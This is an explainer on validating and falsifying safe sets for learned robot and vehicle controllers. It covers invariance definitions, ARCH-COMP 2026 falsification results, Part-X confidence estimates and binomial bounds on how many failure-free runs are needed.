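# Why validating a safe set is harder than falsifying it: test failures, missing ground truth and the limits of reachability analysis for learned controllers

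## What a safe set claims: states, disturbances, runs and failures

In control engineering, a safe set is a region of situations from which a machine, run by a given controller, never fails. For example, a car must keep its distance and a robot must not fall over. Operators can use the safe set to decide when to run the machine, and testers can check the claim by looking for failures that start inside the set. Manufacturers of automated vehicles and robots often call the region an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which their product should work without failing.

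The maker of a two-legged robot controlled by a neural network might claim that it does not fall when told to change speed anywhere between 0 and 1 m/s. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network, trained for Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid that is 1.70 m tall and weighs 64.5 kg. Every 0.02 seconds, the network receives the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the joint positions and speeds, the commanded velocity and its own previous output. It then outputs 23 numbers, one for each joint it controls, which a simple feedback loop turns into motor torques. Training in simulation produced the rule that connects the inputs to the outputs, so the network is called a learned controller. An engineer cannot tell from its design whether the claim about speeds is true.

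### The parts of the claim

A robot's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, including joint positions and speeds, the tilt of the torso and the commanded speed. For a humanoid the full list runs to dozens of numbers, and testers usually work with a much shorter one. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) examined six pairings of simulated legged robots and controllers. For speed changes they kept two numbers, the robot's current walking speed and the speed it should change to. The maker's claim then covers every pair in which both speeds are between 0 and 1 m/s, a range that forms a square. It covers only changes that begin from steady walking, which in these tests meant an average step speed within 0.1 m/s of the nominal speed.

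A disturbance is any influence on the robot's next state that the tester neither sets nor records, such as a shove, a slippery patch, sensor noise, or which foot is on the ground when the command arrives. The tester partly chooses what counts as state and what counts as disturbance. Weng and colleagues treated friction and foot contact as disturbances, but in another of their tests they applied pushes of known strength and added the push forces to the state as two more coordinates.

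A safety claim also needs limits on the disturbance, since no robot stays upright under every conceivable blow. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) assume that the size of the disturbance always stays below some fixed bound. The training set-up for Tiangong 3.0 is a practical example of such limits. Fu and colleagues varied the mass of the robot's base by up to 3 kg either way, scaled its limb masses between 80% and 120% of their nominal values, and suddenly changed the simulated robot's forward speed by up to 5 m/s. Training the controller under these conditions doesn't prove that it survives them.

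With s for the state, ω for the disturbance and t for the time step, the whole arrangement fits on one line:

s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t))

A rule f determines the next state from the current state and disturbance. The rule covers the legs, motors, ground and neural network, as well as the tester's procedure for issuing commands. Nobody can write f out in full for a real robot, so a tester can only start the system in some state and observe what it does.

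One such test is a run, in which the system starts from a chosen state and the tester watches it for a fixed time, called the horizon. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 1,024 simulated runs of a learned humanoid controller with a horizon of 30 seconds, of which 21 (2.1%) ended in a fall. That percentage applies only to that horizon, since a robot that would have fallen in the thirty-first second counts as a success. Runs from the same starting state can also end differently, because the disturbance varies between runs. One of the robots that Weng, Castillo and colleagues tested fell in 3 of 10 attempts to go from a steady 0.2 m/s to 0.8 m/s.

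The failure set is the set of states that the tester treats as failures, and someone has to choose its boundary. For the Atlas R1 humanoid, *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a torso tilt of 30° forwards, backwards or sideways, or a torso height below 40% of normal standing height. A robot that stumbles, leans 25° and recovers has not failed by this rule. Other choices are defensible. Tiangong 3.0 can get up by itself, so a tester might count a fall as a failure only if the robot does not get up again. The same run could then be a failure under one rule and a success under the other. In the example here, failure means falling over, so a robot that stays upright has not failed, even if it never reaches the commanded speed.

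### When a set is safe

Weng, Castillo and colleagues call a set of states safe if it contains no failure state and every run that starts in it stays in it, under any disturbance within the limits.

The definition refers to runs over a fixed, finite horizon, but it can still support the word "never". If every run from the set is still inside it at the horizon, the state at that moment is also a permitted start. A run from there stays inside for another full horizon, and the argument repeats without end. It requires that the next state depend only on the present state and disturbance, and that the limits on the disturbance not loosen with time.

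By the same reasoning, a horizon of one step is enough. *A Set-Based Approach for Robust Control Co-Design* (2023) gives the test in that form. The system never leaves the set if every state it can reach in one step, from anywhere in the set and under any allowed disturbance, is also in the set.

A set with this property is called robustly forward invariant. "Forward" means that the property concerns the future, and "robustly" means that it holds under every allowed disturbance. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)* (2018) distinguishes this from a weaker notion, which requires only that each starting state have at least one possible future that stays in the set. The weak version offers little assurance to someone standing next to the robot, because other possible futures from the same state may leave the set. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*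 (2023) uses the strong version for continuous-time systems controlled by a neural network.

The definition of a safe set must separately rule out failure states, because a set can be invariant and still be unsafe. Weng, Capito and colleagues give the example of the set of states from which a car cannot avoid a crash, which is invariant because a car that enters it never leaves.

In the legged-robot tests, if a run drifts out of the range under test without a fall, Weng and colleagues record the robot as staying at its last state inside the range until it returns. For example, if the range ends at 1 m/s and the robot briefly reaches 1.1 m/s, they record no departure. This is reasonable if only falls matter, but the invariance holds for the recorded states, and the real robot may spend some of its time in states the claim doesn't cover.

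### A system small enough to solve

All of this can be worked out by hand for a system with one variable:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

The state x is how far the robot leans, in arbitrary units, positive to one side and negative to the other. At each step the controller reduces the lean to a fraction a of its previous value, where a is between 0 and 1. Then a push w, of size at most W, shifts the lean in either direction. The system fails when |x| exceeds 2.

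Is the interval from −2 to 2 a safe set? It contains no failure state, so the only question is whether every run stays inside. From a start between −2 and 2, the term a·x lies between −2a and 2a. The push can move the result by at most W, so the next state lies between −(2a + W) and 2a + W. The system can actually reach both ends: a start at x = 2 with the largest push in the same direction lands exactly on 2a + W. All next states therefore lie in the interval exactly when

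2a + W ≤ 2

If the inequality holds, the interval passes the one-step test and is safe for all time. If it does not, starting at x = 2 with the push w = W leads to failure in one step. For a = 0.9 and W = 0.1, the left side is 1.8 + 0.1 = 1.9, so the interval is safe.

Other intervals in the same example show why a safe set must both be invariant and exclude failure states. An interval from −r to r is invariant when 0.9r + 0.1 ≤ r, that is, when r is at least 1. The interval from −3 to 3 is invariant, since a run from x = 3 moves to at most 2.8, but it is not safe because it contains failure states. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is not a safe set either, because a push can carry the system from 0.5 to 0.55. No run from it ever fails, since it lies inside the safe interval from −2 to 2, but showing this requires first establishing that the larger interval is safe.

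The interval from −1 to 1 is the smallest invariant interval. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (2026) proves the corresponding result for linear systems in many variables. If the system settles exponentially without disturbances, and the disturbance is bounded, there is an invariant set that lies inside every other closed invariant set.

### "For every" and "there is one"

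A set is claimed to be safe if, from every starting state in the set and under every allowed sequence of disturbances, the system stays in the set and out of the failure set at all later times. The claim is false if, for at least one starting state in the set and one allowed sequence of disturbances, the system leaves the set or enters the failure set at some later time.

So a single failed run can show that a set is not safe. The robot that fell in 3 of 10 attempts between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s does not satisfy the maker's claim, even though it succeeded seven times from the same start. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the distinction in computer science between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, so one counterexample refutes it. A liveness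 property requires that some good event eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its commanded speed, and no finite run can refute it because the event might still happen later.

Strictly speaking, a run that leaves the set refutes the claim that the set is safe even if the robot never falls, as in the example of the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. Such a run does not refute the maker's simpler claim that the robot does not fall, and testers mostly look for falls.

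Successful runs support a safe set much less strongly than a failure counts against it. Fu and colleagues report about 10 minutes of outdoor walking in total, or some 30,000 time steps of 0.02 seconds, with randomly chosen speed commands and no fall. This is good evidence that the controller works on a real robot, but it covers only the states the robot passed through and the disturbances it met, and it is compatible with a fall the next morning. A safe set also covers starting states nobody tried and pushes that did not occur.

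Published specifications often move from results at particular points to a claim about a whole range. *Booster Lab* (2026) lists a command range for a learned humanoid controller, with walking speeds from −0.6 to 1.0 m/s, sideways speeds up to 0.6 m/s either way and turning rates up to 1.5 radians per second, and reports stable walking over the forward range in hardware trials. The range is a "for every" claim, but trials test only particular points in it, and a table that lists each direction separately doesn't show which combinations were tried. It takes a statistical argument to establish how many failure-free runs would justify such a range, and in what sense.

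### Finding a failure, accepting a set, finding a set

Three different tasks follow from this. Falsification means searching for one run that starts in the candidate set, the region proposed as safe, and fails. Validation means gathering enough evidence to accept that candidate at a stated strength. Quantification means finding a safe set when there is no candidate or the old one has just been refuted. Usage varies, and Corso and colleagues use "safety validation" for the whole field, including falsification.

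Weng, Capito and colleagues illustrate the difference between validation and quantification with a car that follows another. Validation means checking whether the follower is safe at every initial distance above 30 metres, which is a yes-or-no question. Quantification means finding the smallest distance at which the follower stays free of collisions at all possible speeds of the two cars. A quantification procedure can stop only when the set it has found passes validation.

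A line of algebra was enough for all three tasks in the one-variable system. The 2022 paper on legged robots explains why a walking machine is harder: the range of states to cover is large and high-dimensional, and random disturbances mean that visiting a state once does not establish what will happen there the next time. Corso and colleagues write that, for a system a tester can only sample, proving the absence of failures may take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of samples.

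A proof from a mathematical model would avoid the sampling, but it would depend on the model's accuracy. Weng and colleagues object that designers with an accurate enough model could have built a provably safe robot already, and that without one, a second inaccurate model is no basis for checking the first. This objection applies fully where nobody has measured the model's error, but it is too pessimistic where the error is known and small. For instance, Zhang and colleagues measured the error with which Atlas R1 holds a commanded 2.0 m/s, and found 0.13 m/s in simulation and 0.20 m/s on the real robot. A proof that allows for a gap of that size between simulation and reality may still hold.

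Weng, Castillo and colleagues warn that an absolutely safe set may not exist. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) gives conditions under which a permitted region contains no robustly invariant set, whatever the controller does. In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) had already judged absolute safety to be of very little practical value in testing and replaced it with an "almost" safe set, which tolerates a small, stated probability of failure.

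## Refuting a safe set with one failure

Trying to falsify a candidate set from random starts wastes nearly all the runs when failures are rare, so most falsification tools measure how close each run came to failing and use that number to choose the next one. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that compares such tools on a shared collection of simulated systems.

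### Scoring a run by its distance from failure

The tester first writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how a signal behaves over time. Its main operators are "always", for a condition that must hold throughout an interval, and "eventually", for one that must hold at some moment in it. One of the competition's systems is a simulated car with an automatic transmission, whose inputs are a throttle setting between 0 and 100 and a brake setting between 0 and 325. The requirement labelled AT1 is that the car's speed v stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds:

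always over [0, 20]: v < 120

Each run then receives a margin, which the literature calls its robustness. For AT1 the margin is the smallest value of 120 − v(t) during the first 20 seconds. A peak speed of 95 gives a margin of 25, a peak of 118 gives 2, and a peak of 121 gives −1. A negative margin means the run violates the requirement. In longer formulas, "always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For a walking robot that counts as fallen when its torso tilts by 30°, the margin would be 30° minus the largest tilt in the run.

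Next, the tool reduces the input to a short list of numbers. In the competition's fixed format, throttle and brake can change at most once every five seconds, so four throttle values and four brake values describe the first 20 seconds. The tool runs simulations with a few of these lists and computes the margin for each. An optimiser uses the results to propose the next list, and the tool repeats this until a margin is negative or it reaches its limit on runs.

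Suppose the car reaches 120 only when all eight numbers lie in the most favourable fifth of their ranges. A random input then succeeds with probability 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. An optimiser can use the margin to approach a violation gradually. More throttle in any one stretch tends to raise the top speed and shrink the margin, so even a run without a violation shows how to adjust the input.

The tools differ mainly in how they propose the next input. ATheNA uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and mostly keeps those that lower the score. CRLFal trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it at each step for behaviour that contributes to a violation. GLLMPro generates new inputs by prompting a language model (OpenAI's GPT-5 in this competition) with the requirement and the scores so far. ARIsTEO is meant for models that take hours to simulate, so it fits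 a fast approximate model and searches mostly on that.

The margin can also be a poor guide for an optimiser. Under requirement AT6b, if the engine speed ω stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, then the car's speed v must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the margin is the larger of two numbers: the most by which ω exceeds 3,000, and the least by which v falls short of 50. Suppose ω peaks at 3,100 in two runs, while v peaks at 30 in the first and 49 in the second. Both runs have a margin of 100, even though the second came much closer to the speed limit, because engine speeds are measured in much larger numbers than car speeds. The tool ForeSee avoids this by working on one part of the formula at a time, so it never compares the two.

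### The 2026 competition

Eight tools took part. The rules asked for 10 trials of each requirement, since most of the tools make random choices, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Teams ran the trials on their own machines and submitted the inputs they believed caused violations. Khandait then ran these inputs through an independent checker, which tested whether each input lay in the permitted range and whether the reported verdict and margin were right. The checker did not support every system, and teams could enter for only some of the requirements.

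Of the two input formats, the free format let a tool shape its input signals almost as it liked, while the fixed format required the signals to be constant over prescribed stretches. The table gives some of the fixed-format results that Khandait and colleagues report. Each cell shows the number of trials, out of 10, in which the tool found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials.

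| Requirement | Random search | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| AT51: first gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 s | 10 (21) | 10 (14) | 10 (41) | 10 (34) | 10 (36) |
| AT6b: engine speed and car speed, as above | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
| CC5: gaps in a chain of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

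Random search ran 15,000 simulations on AT1 without finding a violation, while CRLFal found one in every trial after about 31 simulations. GLLMPro found one in the first simulation of all ten trials. Its prompt kept the signal names "throttle" and "brake", and a language model trained on text about cars can predict that full throttle and no brake make a car go fast. Such guidance does not always help. On CC5, where about one random input in 37 causes a violation, GLLMPro found none in three of its ten trials.

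The requirement labelled SC is that the pressure in a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network must stay between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. No tool found a violation in either format. The results don't show whether the requirement is true or its violations are very hard to find.

Another requirement, NNx, shows that searches can find no violation even when violations exist. A neural network holds a magnet at a commanded position, and NNx limits how the magnet moves in the first three seconds. No tool that reported a free-format result found a violation. In the fixed format, random search found one in 8 of 10 trials, and a tool called Part-X found one in all 10, which the checker confirmed. The fixed format for this system consists of three constant stretches over 40 seconds, while the free format requires only that jumps be at least 3 seconds apart. With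 evenly spaced stretches, a fixed-format input is also a legal free-format input, so the free-format searches missed violations they could have found.

### When a failure counts

A failure refutes a safety claim only if the claim covers it, and a manufacturer faced with one has several legitimate grounds for objecting.

A failed run may have started outside the candidate set, in which case it doesn't refute the claim that the set is safe. In a simulated test of Cassie, a two-legged robot, Weng, Castillo and colleagues could set the starting speed only to within 0.1 m/s (*On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing*, 2022). If the claim covers starts up to 1 m/s, a fall from a nominal 1 m/s might have begun at 1.08 m/s, outside the set.

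A dispute of this kind arose in the competition. One requirement for an engine's fuel controller applies only while the throttle angle is below 61.2°. ARIsTEO reported violations, but the checker rejected some of the inputs because they contained an angle of exactly 61.2°. The angles in the original tests were all slightly below the limit, and the export to a text file had rounded them up. Khandait and colleagues conclude that ARIsTEO and the checker were both correct. Optimisers often end up at the edge of the permitted range because many systems are weakest there. A tester should therefore store inputs with more digits than the limit has, or look for a second failure further inside the range.

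The disturbance must also be one that the claim allows. This is hard to show if the tester neither set nor recorded it. With a real robot, the tester has to argue from the surroundings that the floor's friction was within the stated range and that nobody touched the machine. This is easier in a simulator, which can log every push.

Sometimes the limits on the disturbance are so loose that no controller could satisfy the claim. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin et al., 2018) gives the example of a slow car that cuts in just ahead of a fast one. With the mass and maximum braking force in the paper's vehicle model, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs about 40 metres to stop. If a stationary car can appear 20 metres ahead, a crash is certain whatever the software does. Such a crash still refutes the claim "never crashes", so the claim has to change, but it is not evidence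 that the controller is bad.

Chou and colleagues therefore look for failures that a better controller would have avoided. They use a model of the car to compute the set of states from which some controller can stay safe under every allowed disturbance. They start their tests on the boundary of that set, where staying safe is difficult but possible, so a failure cannot be blamed on an impossible starting state. The method needs a model of the car but not of the controller. They applied it to simple controllers and to Comma AI's open-source driving software.

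A third objection is that the tool computed the verdict wrongly. FalCAuN, another tool in the competition, samples signals at intervals, between one and five seconds in most of its set-ups, and can miss what happens between samples. For a requirement that some event eventually happens, this can produce a false alarm. If the gap between two cars must exceed 15 metres at some point and does so only between two samples, the tool reports a violation. FalCAuN reported violations in all ten trials of CC4, a requirement that contains an "eventually", and the checker did not confirm them. For a requirement that something must always hold, the tool can instead miss a brief violation.

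Finally, the failure has to come from the system, not the simulator. A simulated robot might slip and fall because the software models ground contact crudely, when the real robot would have stayed up. ARIsTEO handles a smaller version of this problem. When it finds a violation in its fast approximate model, it runs the same input on the original model. If the violation disappears, the tool discards it and uses the result to improve the approximation. Similarly, a tester can repeat a simulated fall on the hardware if the robot can withstand it. Until the fall recurs on the hardware, it refutes only the claim that the simulated robot is safe.

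### "Never fails" and "fails at most 2% of the time"

One valid failure refutes the claim that a controller never fails, but it is almost no evidence against the claim that at most 2% of runs fail, which allows about 20 failures in 1,000 runs. The humanoid controller fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated runs, which is about what a 2% failure rate would produce.

In the competition, three tools found confirmed violations of AT1 in most or all of their trials, so AT1 does not hold for every input. But none of the 15,000 random inputs violated it, which is strong evidence that far fewer than 2% of random inputs do. CRLFal's average of one violation per 31 simulations does not estimate the failure rate, because the tool steered its search towards violations.

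A failure rate also depends on how the inputs are drawn. Uniformly random throttle settings almost never take this car to 120, but a driver who holds the pedal to the floor might do it every time. Anyone who claims a failure rate therefore needs to state which mix of situations it covers, because testing on a different mix tests a different claim. The claim "never fails" doesn't depend on the mix, which is one reason a single failure can refute it.

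### When the search finds nothing

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) observes that most falsification tools support no conclusion if the test budget runs out while every margin is still positive. These tools are fast because they concentrate their runs where failures look likely, which leaves other places thinly tested.

A set that shows no failures against a strong tester may still fail against a weaker one. Weng and colleagues simulated one car following another and compared five ways of driving the lead car to provoke a collision. A neural network trained to do this caused failures in 41% of 1,000 runs, and a hand-written routine caused them in 16%. Yet about 7% of the tested range of states tested as safe against the network but unsafe against the routine. From one such state, the network cut in and braked too early, which gave the following car time to stop, while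 the routine waited and caused a crash.

Part-X is an attempt to get a number out of an unsuccessful search. It divides the space of inputs into boxes and, in each box, fits a Gaussian process to the margins it has measured. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives, for any untested input x, a predicted margin m(x) and a standard error s(x), which grows with distance from the tested inputs. Part-X then sorts the boxes:

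- If m(x) − 1.96·s(x) is above zero everywhere in the box, it counts as satisfying the requirement.
- If m(x) + 1.96·s(x) is below zero everywhere, it counts as violating the requirement.
- Otherwise Part-X cuts the box in two, runs more tests in each half and tries again.

Part-X still uses some runs to test boxes that it has already sorted, mostly where a negative margin is most probable under the model, and reopens a box if the new results contradict its label. It finally estimates the share of the whole input space that violates the requirement, and repeating the whole procedure gives a confidence interval for that share.

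Pedrielli and colleagues tried this on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and it had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds. They varied the initial altitude, ran Part-X 50 times at each value with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared the results with those of 250,000 random simulations.

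From 2,300 feet, all 50 Part-X runs found a crash, and Part-X estimated that 0.0687% of inputs fail, close to the random estimate of 0.0679%. From 2,338.4 feet, the random simulations found no crash, and the aircraft always cleared the ground by at least 0.07 feet. Part-X found a crash in 4 of its 50 runs, with a lowest altitude of −0.04 feet, about a centimetre below ground. Without those four runs, a tester would have had a quarter of a million simulations and no evidence that the system can crash.

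From 2,338.5 feet, Part-X found no crash either. It estimated the failing share at about 3 in a million, with an interval from 0 to 9 in a million. This is nearly the same as its estimate at 2,338.4 feet, where crashes do exist, so the estimate alone could not show whether any exist at 2,338.5 feet. But each extra 0.1 feet of initial altitude raised the lowest point that Part-X found by 0.1 feet, which suggests that crashes stop at an initial altitude of about 2,338.44 feet. At 2,350 feet, the upper end of the interval fell to about 5 in 100 million. Pedrielli and colleagues still call this result inconclusive because the interval contains zero, and they leave it to the engineer to decide whether such a small share is tolerable.

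They also describe the failing share as the probability that a failing input exists, but the share is the probability that a randomly drawn input fails. A failing input can be certain to exist even when the share is one in a billion. A claim that a system "never fails" is false if any failing input exists, and an upper limit on the share doesn't rule that out.

The estimate also depends on assumptions that a tester can't fully check. Part-X assumes the system is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same run, which excludes a robot that falls in 3 of 10 attempts from the same start. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the margin varies smoothly within regions, that the parameters governing the Gaussian process's smoothness are known, and that the first sample of tests is good enough for the model to pass a cross-validation check.

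The competition results suggest that these assumptions can fail badly. For CC4, Part-X found no violation in either input format, and its interval for the share of inputs that cause one ran from zero to zero. ForeSee found violations in 8 of 10 trials, and the checker confirmed them. For AT52, the requirement for second gear, random search needed 74 simulations on average in the fixed format, so roughly 1.3% of inputs must cause a violation. Part-X found violations in all ten trials, but its interval was again zero to zero. For AT6b, its interval was 3% to 20%, although random search implies about 0.2%. Khandait and colleagues print these intervals without analysing them. The F-16 had three inputs, whereas the chain of cars behind CC4 has 40, and a model fitted to at most 2,000 tests can be wrong in far more ways in 40 dimensions. For now, an interval from Part-X is a reasonable guide to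 where to test next but weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Whether one order of testing can beat another

Guided search clearly helped with AT1, but Weng and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to rule out any general advantage. The theorem applies to two testing methods that can draw on the same test cases and differ only in the order they try them. Averaged over all possible black-box systems, the two are equally likely to produce any given sequence of results, so neither finds failures sooner. The theorem adapts the "no free lunch" theorems of optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

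Suppose, for example, that a system can pass or fail each of three test cases, A, B and C. There are eight possible systems, one for each combination of results, and the tester considers them equally likely. Each case fails in four of the eight. If the tester runs A first and it passes, four systems remain, and B and C each fail in two of them, so the result for A gives no reason to prefer B or C. Any two tests find at least one failure in six of the eight systems, no matter how the tester picks the second.

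The conclusion depends on Weng and colleagues' definition of a black box, in which, with no prior knowledge, every rule f that could take the system from one state to the next is equally likely. Under that assumption, a car whose top speed rises steadily with the throttle is no more likely than one whose top speed jumps about at random. The margin by which one run avoided failure therefore carries no information about neighbouring runs.

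The theorem needs a stronger assumption than this one. Its proof assumes that if every single step is equally likely, every whole run is too, but that does not follow when runs can pass through the same state. Suppose a robot has three upright states, a, b and c, and one fallen state, and each upright state is equally likely to lead to any of the four. A two-step run from a goes to b and then to the fallen state. The tester now knows that b leads to a fall, so a run from b is certain to fail. A two-step run from c has a one-half probability of failing, because it falls only if c leads to b or directly to the fallen state. Testing b next is therefore the better choice, even though every rule was equally likely at the outset. The theorem does hold when the result of one test case gives no information about any other, as in the example with A, B and C.

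The competition's systems are not black boxes in this sense, because CRLFal's record would be hard to explain if every rule had been equally likely. On each of the 16 fixed-format requirements for the transmission and the chain of cars, CRLFal found violations in at least as many trials as random search did, and it found violations of AT1 and CC4, which random search never did. The most likely reason is that cars and gearboxes respond to their inputs in fairly regular ways, which an optimiser can exploit. The entrants also knew what they were testing. The requirements had been public since at least the previous year's edition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), and the ATheNA team wrote its search hints after studying each model's inner workings.

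Weng and colleagues point out that successes on particular systems do not refute the theorem, because testers always know something about the system they test. But these successes make the theorem a poor reason to give up guided search on a physical machine, which we know obeys the laws of physics.

A search strategy that works well on one system may not work well on another. On one free-format requirement for the transmission, ARIsTEO found violations in 10 trials and random search in 3. On AT6abc, which combines three requirements for the same transmission, ARIsTEO found none in ten trials, while random search found a violation in every trial, after 59 simulations on average. On AT51, where violations are common, random search was about twice as fast as CRLFal.

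Weng and colleagues found the same thing when they pushed the torso of a simulated Cassie robot under each of two controllers. One controller was most vulnerable to pushes from the rear left, especially at low speed, and the other was weak in a different direction, so the best order of tests for one was a poor order for the other. Harder pushes were not always more dangerous. In one condition, a controller withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell under one of 10.

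A tester with a new learned controller therefore can't assume that the pushes that toppled the previous one should be tried first. Running some random tests alongside the guided search takes little extra effort and protects against a wrong guess. If none of the random tests fails, their number alone also puts an upper limit on how often the system can fail, which guided tests can't do.

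## How many failure-free runs support a safe set

A tester can calculate how many failure-free random runs are needed to show that runs from a candidate set fail no more often than a chosen limit.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose a tester draws each starting state at random from the candidate set, and each run fails with probability p. Then N independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N.

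The maker claims that p is at most ε, a small number such as 0.02. If the claim is false, all N runs succeed with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The tester wants a false claim to pass with probability at most β, another small number:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives N·ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

If that many runs all succeed, the tester can accept the claim with confidence 1 − β. For their simulated walking robots, Weng and colleagues chose ε = 0.02 and β = 0.001, which requires 342 runs. Each run lasted at most 10 seconds, so 342 runs total less than an hour of walking.

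| Tolerated failure probability ε | Confidence 1 − β | Failure-free runs needed | Time at 10 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 135 | 23 minutes |
| 0.02 | 99.9% | 342 | 57 minutes |
| 0.001 | 99% | 4,603 | 13 hours |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 69,075 | 8 days |

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, so N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε. That is 3/ε for 95% confidence, 4.6/ε for 99% and 6.9/ε for 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes only 50% more runs, while dividing the failure rate ε by ten takes ten times as many.

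The 99.9% describes the test procedure, which would wrongly accept at most one in a thousand sets that fail more than 2% of the time. The chance that an accepted set meets the claim can be much lower than 99.9%. Suppose a company tests 10,000 candidate sets, of which 10 never fail and 9,990 fail slightly more than 2% of the time. The test accepts all 10 good sets and about 10 bad ones, so about half of the accepted sets are bad.

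In their paper on automated driving, Weng and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee that the set is invariant with probability at least 1 − β. This claim is too strong. It treats a confidence level as a probability, and the calculation supports only a failure rate of at most ε, while an invariant set allows no exceptions.

### Allowing for some failures

A test that requires zero failures can reject a good controller. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a failure rate twenty times lower than the 2% claim allows, yet it has a 29% chance of failing at least once in 342 runs.

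A tester can instead decide in advance to tolerate k failures and make the test longer. The number of failures in N independent runs follows a binomial distribution, so the requirement becomes

Σ C(N, j) · ε^j · (1 − ε)^(N − j) ≤ β, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N runs fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, which is the earlier bound. With k = 1, ε = 0.02 and N = 458, the two terms are about 0.0001 and 0.0009, and their sum is just under 0.001. At N = 457 the sum is just over 0.001, so tolerating one failure raises the requirement from 342 runs to 458.

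| Failures tolerated | Runs needed (ε = 0.02, β = 0.001) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 342 | 71% | 3% |
| 1 | 458 | 92% | 6% |
| 2 | 557 | 98% | 8% |

The last column shows how much better than the claim a controller has to be. A controller that fails 1% of the time satisfies the 2% claim but would almost never pass these tests. Showing that it satisfies the claim would take a much longer test.

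The tester must choose k, the number of failures allowed, before starting. If a tester plans 342 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 458, a controller with a 2% failure rate gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 0.1% to 0.17%.

The same formula can also work in reverse, giving the highest failure rate compatible with an observed number of failures. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) use it this way in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* to check regions they estimated from data. They require fresh runs for the check, because a region drawn around a set of results will fit those results.

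In one example, they estimated where a Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system that can behave chaotically, ends up after a fixed time. They had 3,000 simulations to divide between drawing the region and testing it, and they set β at one in a billion. With 1,500 simulations for each, they could conclude that at most 1.8% of runs end outside the region. With 2,990 for drawing and only 10 for testing, the limit was 87%, although the region was about the same size. A method that used all 3,000 simulations both to draw the region and to derive its guarantee gave a limit of 3.5% and took 22 minutes, compared with about 15 seconds when the simulations were split.

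### Trial counts for learned robot controllers

At 95% confidence, 50 successes in 50 trials rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, and 10 successes in 10 trials rule out only those above 26%.

For the humanoid controller that fell in 21 of 1,024 simulated runs, the binomial formula gives a failure rate of at most 2.9% at 95% confidence. Despite the falls, this limit is tighter than 50 perfect trials can give, but it doesn't establish a rate below 2%.

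Cutting a test into shorter runs adds no evidence. Tiangong 3.0 walked outdoors for about 10 minutes without a fall. If those minutes count as 20 independent 30-second runs, the failure rate is at most 14% per run at 95% confidence. If they count as 30,000 time steps, the limit is 0.01% per step. Each 30-second run contains 1,500 steps, so a 0.01% risk per step adds up to the same 14% per run.

A few trials can reveal a bad controller much more easily than confirm a good one. Weng and colleagues repeatedly pushed a simulated robot with the same force while it walked at different speeds. At 0.4 m/s it survived at least 100 trials, which limits its failure rate at that speed to about 3% at 95% confidence. At 0.2 m/s it fell in 2 of 5 trials, which shows at the same confidence that it fails at least 7.6% of the time.

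### What refuting and validating cost

If each run fails with probability p, random testing finds its first failure after 1/p runs on average. Showing that the failure probability is at most p takes about 7/p failure-free runs at β = 0.001. For p = 0.0001, finding a failure takes 10,000 runs on average and validation takes 69,075, about seven times as many.

Even this factor comes largely from comparing an average with a near-certainty. A tester who wants a 99.9% chance of finding at least one failure needs (1 − p)^N to be at most 0.001, which is the same inequality as before and gives the same 69,075 runs. A failure-free test of that length supports the claim because it would almost certainly have produced a failure if the claim were false.

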